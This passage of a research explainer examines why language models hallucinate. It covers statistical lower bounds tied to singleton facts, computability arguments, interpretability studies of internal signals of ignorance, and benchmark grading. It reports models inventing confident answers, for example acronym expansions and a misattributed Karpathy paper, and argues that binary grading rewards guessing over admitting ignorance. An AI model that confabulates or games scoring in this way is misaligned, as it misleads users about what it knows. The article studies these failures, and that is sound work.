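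Each of the model's guesses has a probability just below the threshold, so the model labels the 200 true birthdays it has not seen as errors. These make up 20% of the valid half of the quiz, or 10% of the whole. By the theorem, the model's error rate must be at least 2 × 10% − 1/364, or 19.7%. The actual rate is 19.9% rather than 20% because one random guess in 365 is right.

The model could avoid every error by writing only about the 800 people whose birthdays it has memorized. All of its output would then lie above the threshold, compared with 80% of real text. δ would be 20%, and the floor would disappear. The theorem therefore allows for a model that never errs, but that model's output would no longer match the text it learned from.

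### Turing's estimate of what the text leaves out

Applying the theorem to real facts requires knowing how often the model will have to write about something missing from its training text. Alan Turing devised a way to estimate this, which the statistician I. J. Good published in 1953. Kalai and colleagues adapt it as the singleton rate, which is the number of questions that the training text answers exactly once, divided by the total number of training examples. Kalai and Vempala call nearly the same quantity the monofact rate.

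Suppose a text mentions Einstein's birthday 80 times and the birthdays of 20 other people once each. The singleton rate is 20 out of 100 mentions, or 20%. If someone removes one mention at random, there is a 20% chance that none of the other 99 are about the same person. The next mention therefore has about a 20% chance of being about somebody new.

The unavoidable errors concern people whose birthdays the text never gives, and this rate indicates how often such people are likely to come up. It is not the share of people whose birthdays the model gets wrong. In the example, 20 of the 21 people are singletons, but they account for only 20% of the mentions. The model could also get all 20 of their birthdays right, since it can memorize a fact it has seen once.

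Theorem 3 turns this estimate into a floor. Each question has one correct answer, which chance picks from a set of possible answers, independently of every other question. The training text either gives that answer or abstains. For any training method that uses N examples, the following holds with a probability of at least 99%:

error rate ≥ singleton rate − 2/|E| − (35 + 6 ln N)/√N − δ

Here |E| is the number of wrong answers to a question, or the smallest such number if it varies between questions. The 2 appears because each question has two valid responses, the correct answer and an abstention. The term with N allows for chance, since a sample of text may contain unusually many or few singletons.

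Kalai and colleagues prove this in a supplement to the paper. The training text contains no information about the answer to a question it never answers, so the answer can be treated as if it were chosen at random after training. Every possible answer is then equally likely to be correct, and the model mislabels half of these questions in the labelling quiz, as a coin toss would. The factor of 2 in Theorem 1 cancels this half.

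Adding "I don't know" to the training text does not remove the lower bound on the error rate. Suppose the text answers 90% of birthday questions with a date and 10% with "I don't know." A calibrated model copies those proportions, so when asked about people it has never read about, it abstains 10% of the time and invents a date the other 90%. It has learned how often writers abstain, which does not depend on what is missing from the model's training data.

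### A floor for birthdays

With a singleton rate of 20%, 364 wrong dates and 100 million training examples, the term 2/|E| is 2/364, or about 0.5 percentage points. The natural logarithm of 100 million is about 18.4, so the correction for luck is (35 + 6 × 18.4)/10,000, or about 1.5 points. The floor is therefore 20 − 0.5 − 1.5, or about 18%, minus δ.

The result depends heavily on the number of examples. The table keeps the singleton rate at 20%.

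| Birthday examples in the training text | Correction for luck | Floor before subtracting δ |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 90.3 points | none |
| 1 million | 11.8 points | 7.7% |
| 100 million | 1.5 points | 18.0% |
| 10 billion | 0.2 points | 19.3% |

With 10,000 examples, the formula gives a negative number, which is uninformative because an error rate can't be below zero anyway. This doesn't mean a model trained on so few examples would be accurate. The correction arises because the proof is conservative, not because of how the model behaves.

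The 2023 bound subtracts only 7/√N for luck, which is 7 percentage points for 10,000 examples, but it also subtracts 300 times the ratio of true facts to possible false ones. For birthdays that ratio is 1 to 364, so this term alone is 82 points and removes the floor. The bound works better for facts with billions of possible false versions, such as who ate what, where and when. With a singleton rate of 20%, the floor for such facts would be about 13% even with 10,000 examples, minus the model's miscalibration.

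Kalai and colleagues also show that a much higher floor would not hold for every calibrated model. They construct a learning method that memorizes every answer in the text and otherwise guesses at random, as in the example with 1,000 people. Its δ is zero, and with 100 million birthday examples its error rate is at most about 20.1%. If a calibrated pretrained model does much worse than that on birthdays, something other than missing facts must be causing the extra errors.

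### Whether the premises hold

The theorems assume that training text contains no errors, although real training text does. This does little to weaken the argument, because Kalai and colleagues chose the assumption to show that clean data would not be enough to prevent errors, and they expect real data to make error rates higher. A model that has read a myth many times will tend to repeat it, in addition to inventing dates for people it has never read about.

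The premise that facts are arbitrary is more restrictive. A birthday is nearly arbitrary, because nothing else about a person reveals the date, but a person's name and first language narrow down their birthplace. Kalai and Vempala similarly note that a model may learn the habits of people who eat the same lunch every day, and so hallucinate less about their lunches. The floor therefore applies only to the part of a fact that cannot be guessed from the rest of the text.

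Kalai and Vempala also assume in their simplest bound that, after training, every unseen statement is equally likely to be true and equally likely to come up. They prove a weaker version without the second assumption, in which the correction grows with the size of the training set. *Innovation* (2026), a later theoretical paper, points out that this version becomes vacuous once the training set is large enough.

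The argument also assumes that users' questions cover the same subjects, in the same proportions, as the training examples. Kalai and colleagues call this unrealistic and suggest that error rates may be even higher without it. They would be higher if people asked about subjects more obscure than those in the training text. But if people mostly ask about celebrities and capital cities, the error rate could be well below the calculated floor.

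The argument then depends on calibration, and Kalai and colleagues give a simple reason to expect δ to be small after pretraining. Suppose 85% of a model's output lies above the threshold but only 80% of real text does. Scaling down the probabilities above the threshold and raising the rest would make the model better at predicting the text. Pretraining adjusts the model to predict text as well as possible, so it should remove such a gap. δ is the rate at which the prediction loss changes as this scaling begins, so it must be zero wherever no small adjustment improves the predictions. This reasoning holds only if the model is flexible enough to make the adjustment.

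The evidence for this from real models is indirect. OpenAI tested GPT-4 on multiple-choice questions, comparing its confidence in options A to D with how often they were right. The model was well calibrated after pretraining but less so after reinforcement learning. Kalai and Vempala note that their theorem concerns a different kind of calibration, which applies to the facts in freely generated text. They say this kind may be impossible to measure in practice because a single fact can be worded in so many ways. Kalai and colleagues do not report a value of δ for any commercial model.

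### What post-training can change

Despite their paper's title, Kalai and Vempala warn readers not to conclude that hallucination is inevitable. The title refers only to calibrated models, and developers can give up calibration. OpenAI's 2025 preprint of the *Nature* paper states that hallucinations are inevitable only for base (pretrained) models.

A model can give up this kind of calibration without its confidence becoming less trustworthy. If a model gives every birthday it has learned and abstains on all the others, the confidence it reports in each answer could be perfectly accurate. The model's δ would still be large, because it abstains far more often than people do in the training text. When Kalai and colleagues write that models should be poorly calibrated after post-training, they mean that a model should stop imitating how often people give an answer.

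The theorems therefore allow a model to greatly reduce its error rate by abstaining, as Gemini 3.1 Pro did on AA-Omniscience. But a minimum error rate for pretrained models cannot explain why other assistants still guess after post-training. Kalai and colleagues blame the way tests grade answers.

The theorems explain why developers have to teach models to abstain during post-training, because a pretrained model will still answer some questions about facts missing from its data. To do this without losing correct answers, developers need some sign of which facts the model lacks.

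### Tests of the singleton prediction

Nobody outside the company that trained a commercial model can count how often each fact appears in its training data, so researchers have tested the theory on small models whose data they control. In *Hallucination, Monofacts, and Miscalibration*, Miao and Kearns (2025) used n-gram models, which predict each word from the few words before it. They varied the share of facts that appeared exactly once in the training data and measured how often the models generated false statements.

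The hallucination rate rose in a nearly straight line, from about 0% when no facts were singletons to about 50% when all of them were. The direction matches the theory, but the slope is half what one might expect from the rule of thumb that a singleton rate of 20% means a hallucination rate of at least 20%. That rule works only when miscalibration is close to zero, and in these simple models miscalibration rose with the singleton rate. The full inequality subtracts miscalibration, so it allows for the lower slope.

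Miao and Kearns then kept the singleton rate fixed and made the models less calibrated by giving some training examples extra weight. Giving extra weight to 312 examples, about 6% of the data, halved the hallucination rate in some cases. The effect was strongest when the singleton rate was high. Like the model that writes only about the 800 familiar people, a model that repeats familiar facts too often produces fewer invented ones.

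Kalai and colleagues think these results largely support the predicted relationship, and *Tracing the Scientific Discovery Capacity of LLMs to Their Training Data* (2026) also describes them as matching the theory. The results are good evidence that the mechanism works in a controlled setting, but they do not show how much of a large model's error rate comes from it. A developer could find out by counting singletons for one kind of fact, such as birthdays, and comparing the count with its pretrained model's errors before any post-training.

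Results from finished assistants provide only a loose check of the theory. Models rarely get the capitals of countries wrong, and capitals appear many times in the training text. That fits the theory, but it does not test the minimum error rate the theory predicts for facts that appear only once.

### Invented references and poor model fit

Invented references, which were among the best-known hallucinations of the early chatbots, look like a counterexample. A paper's title usually appears in several places, such as journal pages, other papers' reference lists and the author's CV, because authors and publishers want people to notice their work. Kalai and Vempala point out that this is true even of papers nobody cites. References should therefore have a low singleton rate, so the theorem sets almost no minimum hallucination rate for them.

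Kalai and colleagues acknowledge this. It does not contradict the theorem, which sets only a minimum error rate that the actual rate can far exceed. They suggest the cause could be poor model fit, meaning the model represents a certain kind of knowledge badly even though the training text contains it. A database built from the same text would store every title exactly, but a neural network has to encode the titles, along with everything else it learns, in a limited set of numbers.

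Their general result for poor fit replaces the misclassification rate in Theorem 1 with the lowest rate that any model of the same type could achieve. They illustrate it with trigram models, common in the 1980s and 1990s, which choose each word based only on the two words before it. Such a model has to complete "She lost it and was completely out of" and "He lost it and was completely out of" with either "her mind" or "his mind". The two words before the ending are "out of" in both sentences, so the model has no basis for choosing the right ending. If the two sentences are equally common, it must be wrong at least half the time, however much text it is trained on.

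Letter counting is a modern example. In OpenAI's preprint, DeepSeek-V3 was asked how many Ds are in "DEEPSEEK" and answered 2 or 3 in ten separate trials. Meta's assistant and Claude 3.7 Sonnet did no better, and some answers were as high as 7. The reasoning model DeepSeek-R1 spelled the word out letter by letter and correctly found one D. The training data contained what a model needs to count letters, and spelling the word out was enough to correct the error.

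The same could be true of references. The newest models of 2026 rarely invented references on prompts where GPT-3.5 often did. That decline is easier to explain if the errors came from poor fit than if the titles were missing from the training text. But it doesn't prove that poor fit was the cause, because newer models were also post-trained differently and may have learned to cite only works they can reproduce accurately.

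Nobody has measured how well the best possible network of a given size could recognize real references, so poor fit remains a plausible guess. The lack of such a measurement also makes the theory hard to refute with commercial models. One can attribute many errors on facts with a low singleton rate to poor fit, and few errors on facts with a high singleton rate to miscalibration. Simulations avoid this problem because researchers can measure each quantity separately.

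OpenAI's preprint lists other causes of error unrelated to singletons. A question, such as whether a pound of feathers weighs less than a pound of lead, may be unlike anything in the training text. A request may also be too hard to compute, such as decrypting a message without the key. No amount of training helps in the second case, though the model can still abstain.

### The computability argument

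Xu, Jain and Kankanhalli (2024), in *Hallucination is Inevitable*, argue for the much broader conclusion that no language model can be free of hallucination, whatever its design, training data or prompts. Their proof uses the theory of computation instead of statistics, and does not depend on calibration.

They treat a language model as a program that gives an output for every possible input, and truth as a function that assigns each input exactly one correct output. A model hallucinates if, at every stage of its training, it gives an incorrect output for at least one input. The proof uses diagonalization, a method Georg Cantor introduced in the nineteenth century.

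The argument uses a table with a row for each model and a column for each possible question, where each cell holds that model's answer to that question. The correct answer to each question is defined as the diagonal entry in its column plus one, so it always differs from the answer on the diagonal.

| | Question 1 | Question 2 | Question 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 4 | 7 | 1 |
| Model B | 2 | 9 | 1 |
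| Model C | 4 | 9 | 3 |
| Correct answer, by definition | 5 | 10 | 4 |

Model A is wrong on question 1, model B on question 2 and model C on question 3. The same construction works for an infinite list of models. More training doesn't help, because the list counts each stage of a model's training as a separate model. Xu and colleagues then strengthen the result by making each correct answer differ from the answers of all the models listed so far. Model B is then wrong on question 2 and every later question, so each model is wrong on infinitely many questions.

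They also name some tasks that no current model can do. One is to list all strings of a given length that use only two characters. There are over a million such strings of length 20, and the number doubles with each extra character, so any model whose computing time grows more slowly than that soon becomes unable to complete the list.

The proof is sound, but its conclusion about real models is weak. It defines the correct answers to contradict the ones the models have already given. This shows that every model fails on some conceivable set of correct answers, but not that anyone would ever ask the questions it fails on. Xu and colleagues extend the result to real models on the grounds that their formal world is part of the real one. They concede that the theorem does not explain errors on problems a model can compute. Recalling a birthday or a paper's title takes very little computation,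 so the theorem explains hardly any of the errors that benchmarks such as SimpleQA measure.

Xu and colleagues also accept that their main theorem does not apply to models that can consult a database or a search engine. The theorem covers models that learn only from examples of questions and answers, and these tools give a model another source of information about the truth.

### A model that abstains

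OpenAI's preprint counters the claim that hallucination is inevitable with the example of a simple system made up of a question-and-answer database and a calculator. The system answers questions that either can handle, such as the chemical symbol for gold or the sum of 3 and 8, and never hallucinates because it responds "I don't know" to everything else.

Xu and colleagues had partly anticipated this reply. They agree that a model that never answers will never hallucinate, but maintain that any model that answers some questions outside its training data will hallucinate "in some formal world". The calculator answers such questions, since nobody has to train it on every sum. By their argument, it hallucinates in a formal world where one of those sums has a different result. In the actual world 3 and 8 make 11, so this is no reason to distrust the calculator.

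The machine shows that hallucination is avoidable, but it would make a poor assistant. On a test of expert knowledge it would abstain from almost everything, much like the tiny model that had the lowest hallucination rate on AA-Omniscience in September 2026. Because a model can abstain, errors are not logically necessary, but the practical question remains of how many correct answers it must lose to avoid the wrong ones.

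### Errors that are unavoidable but rare

Suzuki, He and colleagues (2025), in *Hallucinations are inevitable but can be made statistically negligible*, accept the computability theorem but dispute its importance. A model may fail on infinitely many inputs and still almost never fail in use, because people hardly ever enter those inputs. For example, users might ask question 1 half the time, question 2 a quarter of the time, question 3 an eighth of the time, and so on. A model that is wrong on every question after the twentieth would then be wrong on infinitely many questions, but users would see an error only about once in a million questions.

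Suzuki and colleagues prove that, whatever the correct answers are and however often people ask each question, there is a training method that makes the probability of hallucination as small as anyone likes. It needs enough training examples, all of them correct and distributed like users' questions. The method in the proof memorizes every question and answer in its data and returns an empty response to anything else.

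The amount of data required grows exponentially with the length of the questions, and there are about 4 × 10²⁸ possible 20-character strings using the 26 letters and a space. Suzuki and colleagues acknowledge this and show that, without assumptions about language, no other method could work with much less data. Real questions follow patterns that a model can learn, so practical models need far less data than the proof requires. The result refutes the claim that computability makes hallucination a practical problem, but it does not show how to build a reliable model.

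It is also compatible with Kalai and Vempala's floor. Once the training text covers nearly every question that people ask, few facts appear in it only once, so the singleton rate approaches zero and the floor disappears along with the errors. The two results apply to different amounts of data, since Kalai and Vempala consider text that is large but still has gaps.

More text will probably narrow those gaps without closing them. Kalai and Vempala note that in many kinds of data, a constant share of the distinct items appears only once, however large the collection becomes. The singleton rate can still fall, because it divides by all the examples, including repetitions of popular facts. But people keep producing facts that only one document records, such as those in obituaries and town meeting minutes, and a model cannot infer such facts if they were recorded after its training text was collected.

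## Whether models can tell what they do not know

A model can replace its wrong answers with abstentions only if it has some internal signal that distinguishes the questions it would get wrong from those it would get right. Suppose a model would answer 60 of 100 questions correctly, and its developers train it to abstain on 40. If the signal were perfect, the model would give 60 correct answers and no wrong ones. If it had no signal, it would abstain at random, losing on average 24 correct answers and avoiding 16 wrong ones, and 40% of its remaining answers would still be wrong.

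Whether models can tell what they do not know matters for the two explanations of why hallucination has persisted. If models have a usable signal of their own ignorance, guessing is a behaviour that developers could train away by rewarding abstention. Without such a signal, the same rewards would only make models abstain more, often on questions they could have answered correctly. Here, "knowing" a fact means only being able to state it reliably.

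### The case that no such sign exists

The strongest denial comes from Ackermann and Emanuilov (2025), in *Incentives or Ontology?*, a reply to OpenAI's argument that grading rewards guessing. They hold that hallucination is inherent in the transformer, the type of neural network behind today's language models. Their case rests on three premises:

- A transformer must always produce another token, so it has no way to withhold an answer.
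- It cannot detect missing grounding, by which they mean a connection to facts in the world. A rarely mentioned fact and an absent one both register only as a weak statistical signal.
- Abstention is just another pattern learned from training text. The model writes "I don't know" when the context resembles earlier examples of abstention, and otherwise it makes something up.

They support this with an experiment on a "Licensing Oracle", a program that checks each of the model's proposed answers against a structured database before the user sees it. If the oracle can't confirm an answer, it forces the model to abstain. In tests on American rivers and on philosophers, every answer that the oracle let through was correct. Without the oracle, the model still gave false answers, even when prompts or fine-tuning had given it the option to abstain.

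The experiment shows that a good database can detect false answers, but it does not rule out that something inside the model could detect some of them too. It also does not establish how many correct answers such a checker would block on subjects its database covers poorly. Ackermann and Emanuilov accept that incentives may reduce the number of guesses, and deny only that incentives can remove the cause. A developer who wants fewer errors does not need to remove the cause, because a sign of ignorance that is right most of the time would be enough to make abstention worthwhile.

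### "I don't know" is also an output

A transformer always produces another token, but the tokens can spell out an abstention, so the need to output something doesn't force a model to guess. Ackermann and Emanuilov allow for this when they describe abstention as a learned sequence of tokens. The argument therefore has to rest on the claim that the model cannot tell when abstaining is appropriate.

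Results on AA-Omniscience cast doubt on that claim. Per 100 questions, Gemini 3.1 Pro gave 18 fewer wrong answers than Gemini 3 Pro and lost less than one correct answer. If it had avoided those wrong answers by abstaining at random on questions that Gemini 3 Pro answered, it would have lost about 25 correct ones. Newly learned facts could have offset part of that loss, but the model would have had to learn a great many.

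### Early evidence from calibration

Researchers were testing whether models knew their own limits before ChatGPT was released. In *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know* (2022), Kadavath and colleagues at Anthropic found that larger models were well calibrated on multiple-choice and true-or-false questions when the questions were suitably formatted.

The researchers then tried two ways of getting a confidence score for open questions. In the first, P(True), the model proposes an answer and then estimates the probability that it is true. The estimates were encouraging, and they improved when the researchers first showed the model several of its own alternative answers. In the second, P(IK), short for "I know", the researchers trained the model to predict whether it would get a question right, without considering any particular answer.

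P(IK) worked well on the kinds of task used in training and generalized partly to others, where it was less well calibrated. It also rose when the researchers added relevant source material or hints for solving a math problem to the prompt. This increase is hard to reconcile with the claim that a transformer can't detect whether it has the information it needs.

A developer who wants a model to abstain can use such a score if it is lower, on average, when the answer is wrong, which researchers can measure. This is true even if the scores are statistical variables and not judgements about knowledge, as Ackermann and Emanuilov would argue.

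Post-training can make a model's probabilities less reliable, as it did in OpenAI's multiple-choice test of GPT-4, so developers cannot assume that an assistant's probabilities are as trustworthy as the pretrained model's. The test measured only the probabilities of the answer options, so it doesn't show that the model had lost the underlying information.

### Semantic entropy

A model's confidence is easy to measure on multiple-choice questions because each answer is a single letter. In free text, a model can spread its probability over many wordings of the same answer and look uncertain when it is not. Farquhar and colleagues designed semantic entropy to measure uncertainty about an answer's meaning rather than its wording.

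1. Put the same question to the model ten times, changing only the random seed.
2. Group the answers by meaning. Two answers belong together if each implies the other in the context of the question, which a second language model decides.
3. Add up the probability p of each group and calculate the entropy, −Σ p ln p. If the model's probabilities aren't available, use each group's share of the ten answers.

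The table applies the simpler version, with shares, to three invented sets of ten answers.

| Ten answers to one question | Group sizes | Semantic entropy |
|---|---|---|
| "Paris", "It's Paris" and "France's capital Paris", in any mixture | 10 | 0 |
| Drug target KRAS G12C seven times, KRAS G12D three times | 7 and 3 | 0.61 |
| Ten different birthdays for the same person | 1 each | 2.30 |

High entropy suggests a confabulation. Software around the model can then withhold the answer, warn the user or search for a source.

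Farquhar and colleagues tested the method on six open models from the LLaMA 2, Falcon and Mistral families, using five sets of questions covering trivia, general knowledge, life sciences, web searches and mathematical word problems. They left out the passages that accompany some questions, so the models had to answer from memory. They scored each method by its AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen correct answer gets a higher confidence score than a randomly chosen wrong one. Random guessing would score 0.5 and a perfect method would score 1.

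Semantic entropy, which groups answers by meaning, averaged 0.790, compared with 0.691 for entropy calculated over exact wordings, 0.698 for P(True), and 0.687 for a classifier trained on the models' internal activity. The low score for exact wordings partly supports Ackermann and Emanuilov, since the raw probability of a sentence is a poor guide to whether it is true. Probability becomes a much better guide when the answers are grouped by meaning.

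For longer texts, Farquhar and colleagues split biographies written by GPT-4 into separate claims. For each claim, a model wrote questions to which the claim could be the answer, and GPT-4 answered each question three more times. If the new answers disagreed with each other or with the original claim, the claim was probably a confabulation. This worked better than asking GPT-4 whether the claim was likely to be true.

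The method cannot detect errors that a model repeats consistently. If a model has learned the false claim that cracking your knuckles causes arthritis, all ten answers may agree, making the entropy zero. The method can also flag correct answers. One model dated the launch of BSkyB's digital service to 1 October 1998 in some answers and only to 1998 in others. The grouping step treated these as different meanings, so the method flagged the answer.

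Li and Du point out that the groups can also depend on the order in which the program processes the answers. Their alternative lets an answer belong partly to several groups, and they report steadier estimates with only a few samples.

Semantic entropy measures how much a model's answers to the same question differ in meaning. It shows that outside software can extract information about the model's ignorance from its output. It does not show that the model itself can act on this information, since a model writing one answer has no access to the others it might have written. Whether it can depends on what happens inside the model before it answers.

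### Features that mark unfamiliar names

A model's intermediate results are long lists of numbers. In *Do I Know This Entity?*, Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues (2024) analysed these lists with sparse autoencoders, separate networks that break each list down into a small number of active "features". Researchers can look for features that are active in one kind of text but not another.

The researchers studied two of Google's open models, Gemma 2 2B and 9B, and repeated the work on Meta's Llama 3.1 8B. They asked each model for facts about basketball players, films, cities and songs. They classed an entity as known if the model got at least two facts about it right, and as unknown if the model got all of them wrong.

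In all four categories, some features were active almost only on known names and others almost only on unknown ones. In Gemma 2 2B, one feature responded to LeBron James, the film *12 Angry Men* and "Yellow Submarine". Another responded to an invented player called Wilson Brown, to "20 Angry Men" and to "Turquoise Submarine". The researchers also tested the titles of 283 songs released after the models' training data ended. As expected, the unknown-name features were active more often on these titles and the known-name features less often.

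To test whether the features affect behaviour, Ferrando and colleagues changed the features' strength while the chat version of the model responded to 100 questions about unknown entities. Strengthening the unknown-name feature made Gemma 2 2B decline almost every question. Removing that feature's direction from the model's weights greatly reduced refusals. Strengthening the known-name feature reduced refusals only slightly overall, but led the model to invent details about Wilson Brown. The effects were similar but weaker in the two larger models.

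The interventions were about twice the normal size of the model's activity at that point, so they may overstate what the features do in ordinary use. The researchers compared them with equally strong changes to ten randomly chosen features to check that the disturbance alone did not cause the effect.

The experiment also bears on the claim that abstention is only a learned pattern. The autoencoders came from the pretrained model, which nobody had yet trained to decline questions, but the same features controlled refusals in the chat model. Post-training had apparently connected refusal to an existing sign of unfamiliarity. Ackermann and Emanuilov are right that abstention is learned, but a learned refusal can still reflect a gap in the model's knowledge if its trigger is related to that gap.

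When the researchers asked Gemma 2 2B whether it was sure it knew a given entity, it leaned towards "yes" even for unknown ones. Changing the features shifted its reply a little. A user who asks "Are you sure?" may therefore get a less reliable answer than the model's internal signal would give.

### Declining as the default

Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025) describes a related mechanism in a commercial assistant, Claude 3.5 Haiku. A circuit (a group of connected features) is active by default and makes the model reply that it lacks the information to answer. When the model is asked about a familiar person, such as the basketball player Michael Jordan, features for known entities suppress this circuit and the model answers. When it is asked about Michael Batkin, an unfamiliar name, the circuit stays active and the model declines to answer.

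When the researchers artificially activated the "known answer" features, the model fairly consistently claimed that Batkin played chess. After post-training, this model declines to answer unless something overrides that default, which is nearly the opposite of the view that a transformer cannot decline.

The account comes from close study of a few prompts in one small model, and Anthropic acknowledges that its method captures only a fraction of the computation even for short prompts. Some interventions also failed. Activating the features for unknown names was not enough to make the model decline the question about Michael Jordan, so the circuit is probably only part of the mechanism.

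### When the sign is present and the model answers anyway

A sign that a model does not know the answer is of little use if it seldom changes what the model says. In *The Commit-Abstain Circuit*, Nguyen, Xu and colleagues (2026) examined how often it does so in ten open models with 3 to 14 billion parameters, from the Qwen 3.5, Gemma 3, Llama 3, Ministral 3 and Phi-4 families. They used three sets of questions, some answerable and some not. The unanswerable ones included questions with no definitive answer, questions about a passage that did not contain the answer, and multi-step questions with a necessary document removed.

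Just before a model writes its first word, it scores every possible token. Nguyen and colleagues took the highest score among tokens that begin an answer and subtracted the highest among tokens that begin an abstention. A positive difference predicts that the model will answer rather than abstain. This prediction matched the model's full response in 97.6% of cases.

The difference was usually lower for unanswerable questions, with an average AUROC of 0.811, so the models carried information about which questions had no answer. But the score still favoured answering on 27% of the unanswerable questions, ranging from 11% for the 9-billion-parameter Qwen model to 41% for the smallest Gemma.

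The researchers traced the decision to a small set of components, typically about 5% of those in a model. Components that promote answering tend to act in earlier layers, while those that promote abstaining come later and often fail to outweigh them. The next table shows what happened when the researchers amplified each group up to threefold. The last row is for a small separate classifier that they trained to use the components' activity to decide whether to abstain.

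| | Unanswerable questions answered | Answerable questions declined |
|---|---|---|
| Models unchanged | 29.6% | 32.0% |
| Answering components amplified | 41.8% | 21.0% |
| Abstaining components amplified | 19.7% | 41.5% |
| Separate classifier | about 24.5% | 12.7% |

Amplifying either group changed behaviour in all ten models, but it mostly replaced one kind of mistake with the other. Making a model more cautious in general therefore does not necessarily improve its judgement about when to be cautious.

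The classifier improved that judgement, making the right decision on 81.4% of questions, against 69.2% for the models themselves. A similar classifier that read randomly chosen components did no better than the models. The 24.5% is calculated from the published accuracy, assuming equal numbers of answerable and unanswerable questions, which the other figures imply. By that calculation, most of the improvement came from declining fewer answerable questions, and the number of invented answers fell only modestly.

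The classifier also helped on two sets of questions it had not been trained on, although the average gain fell from 12.2 to 6.9 percentage points. P(IK) was similarly weaker on new tasks. Ackermann and Emanuilov are thus partly right that learned abstention depends on familiar cues, but the dependence is far from complete.

Semantic entropy had an average AUROC of about 0.53 on this test, barely better than chance. This is probably because a model that declines all ten times produces no more spread than one that gives the same correct answer ten times. Semantic entropy predicts whether an answer is wrong, which is a different task from recognizing that a question has no answer.

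Nguyen and colleagues likewise limit their conclusions to unanswerable questions. Their results explain how a model can contain a signal that a question may be unanswerable and still answer it, as reasoning models do when they express doubt in the chain of thought and then give a definite answer. The results are weaker evidence about errors of memory, because a missing document can leave visible gaps in the prompt, whereas nothing in a question about an obscure person's birthday shows whether the model learned the date.

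### Names that a model half knows

Models have the most trouble judging what they remember when they recognize a name but have little information about the person. Anthropic found that the familiar name can activate a "known entity" feature, which suppresses the circuit that makes the model decline to answer by default. The model then makes up a plausible answer.

Anthropic's researchers asked Claude 3.5 Haiku to name a paper by the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy, and it named "ImageNet Classification with Deep Convolutional Neural Networks", a famous paper in his field that he did not write. They found that several of the model's features for known names and answers were active, though more weakly than when it was asked about Michael Jordan. When the researchers suppressed these features strongly enough, the model declined to answer. It had declined without intervention when asked the same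 question about Josh Batson, a less well-known researcher.

The failure arises because recognizing a person is only a rough guide to knowing a particular fact about them. Suppose a model is asked for the birthplaces of 100 minor scientists. It recognizes all the names but has learned only 30 of the birthplaces. If it can judge its knowledge only by whether a name is familiar, it can answer every question and get about 70 wrong, or decline them all and lose 30 correct answers. Rewarding abstention would change which of these it does, but the model would still need some sign tied to the birthplace itself to separate the 30 from the 70.

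The default circuit also offers a possible mechanism for the HalluHard result that models hallucinated more about obscure real works than about invented ones.

The clean separation that Ferrando and colleagues found does not cover these cases, because they discarded every entity that fell between their two categories, such as a player about whom the model got only one fact right. Discarding them was reasonable for finding the features, but it removed the names on which familiarity is most likely to mislead.

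They did find another feature that is closer to what is needed for half-known names. In the chat version of Gemma 2B, an older model, this feature was more active before wrong answers than before correct ones, even though the model had attempted an answer in both cases. It also responds to ordinary text about undisclosed information, such as a report that the cause of a fire remains under investigation. It predicted errors with an AUROC of 0.73, which is better than chance, but a model that used it to decide when to abstain would get many of those decisions wrong. A similar feature appeared in Gemma 2 9B.

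Repeated sampling might help with half-known names, because a model guessing a birthplace will often name different towns from one sample to the next. It would work less well in a case like Karpathy's if one famous paper is so plausible that the model names it nearly every time. The entities that Ferrando and colleagues set aside would make a good test of both methods, because tests have already shown that the model knows some facts about them but not others.

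## The argument that grading rewarded confident guessing

Models carry at least a partial sign of what they do not know, yet many of them still guess. In November 2025, Kalai and colleagues asked three chatbots what "PGGB" stands for. ChatGPT offered "Polynomial Gaussian Gradient Bandwidth", Claude named an investment fund and DeepSeek answered "Perfect Guard Group Buy". All three were wrong, and none of them admitted ignorance or asked for context. Kalai and colleagues compare such models to students in an exam where a blank answer earns nothing. Their argument has five steps:

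1. When a test gives 1 for a correct answer and 0 for everything else, a guess never scores worse than an abstention.
2. Most influential benchmarks score answers this way.
3. Developers choose between models and methods by their benchmark scores.
4. Guessing therefore survives post-training, although developers have ways to reduce it.
5. Benchmarks should therefore stop rewarding it.

The mathematics is sound and the review of benchmarks is mostly persuasive. There is less evidence that benchmark scores influence developers, and the published experiment does not test whether training under different grading would produce different models.

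### Why a guess never scores worse

In Observation 1, Kalai and colleagues prove that under a binary grader, some guess always earns more on average than abstaining. A binary grader gives every response either 0 or 1, and always gives an abstention 0. The proof holds whatever probabilities the model assigns to each response being correct. Since some response must be correct, these probabilities add up to at least 1, so at least one of them is above zero, and giving that response earns more on average than the 0 for abstaining. The same is true under the outcome rewards used to train reasoning models.

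The expected reward for guessing depends on how much the model knows. If it knows nothing about a person's birthday, any date earns 1/365 of a point on average. If it has narrowed the choice to two dates, a guess earns 1/2. On 100 birthdays about which it knows nothing, guessing raises its accuracy by about a quarter of a percentage point, too little for a developer to notice. Binary grading therefore explains educated guesses well but dates made up at random poorly. It can explain the random dates only with the further assumption that models learn a habit of answering where guesses are often right and carry it over to questions where guesses almost never are. This assumption is plausible, since training on competition mathematics made models abstain less on unrelated factual questions.

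Observation 1 also requires every question to have a correct answer other than an abstention. BBQ, a test of social bias, deliberately includes questions that don't meet this condition. In one, a Christian and a Muslim both fled the scene of a bombing, and the model is asked who probably planted the bomb. The correct option is that nobody can know, so naming either person is marked wrong.

### What ten benchmarks reward

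Kalai and colleagues examined four well-known leaderboards in June 2025 to find out how common binary grading is. Two, HELM Capabilities and the Open LLM Leaderboard, combine existing tests, and the other two each report a single test. The four leaderboards together cover ten benchmarks.

| Benchmark | Task | Credit for "I don't know" |
|---|---|---|
| MMLU-Pro, GPQA | Multiple-choice exams | None |
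| Omni-MATH, MATH (Level 5) | Competition mathematics | None |
| BIG-Bench Hard, MuSR | Reasoning problems | None |
| IFEval | Following detailed instructions, such as using no commas | Practically none |
| SWE-bench | Repairing real software | None |
| Humanity's Last Exam | Very hard expert questions | None |
| WildBench | Replying to real users' messages | Slight |

Even WildBench may favour guessing. Its grading model scores replies from 1 to 10, giving 3 or 4 to a reply that does not meaningfully help the user and 5 or 6 to a fair reply with problems such as factual errors or hallucinations. "I don't know" could therefore score below a reply that sounds helpful but contains a falsehood.

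The count of nine out of ten overstates the problem somewhat, because a wrong attempt does little harm on several of these tests. On SWE-bench, for example, the software's own tests catch a faulty repair. Jackson and colleagues drew this distinction when they launched AA-Omniscience, saying that models should never make up facts but that an attempt that might fail is useful when writing new code. Benchmarks that depend heavily on recall, such as MMLU-Pro, GPQA and Humanity's Last Exam, reward confabulation most directly.

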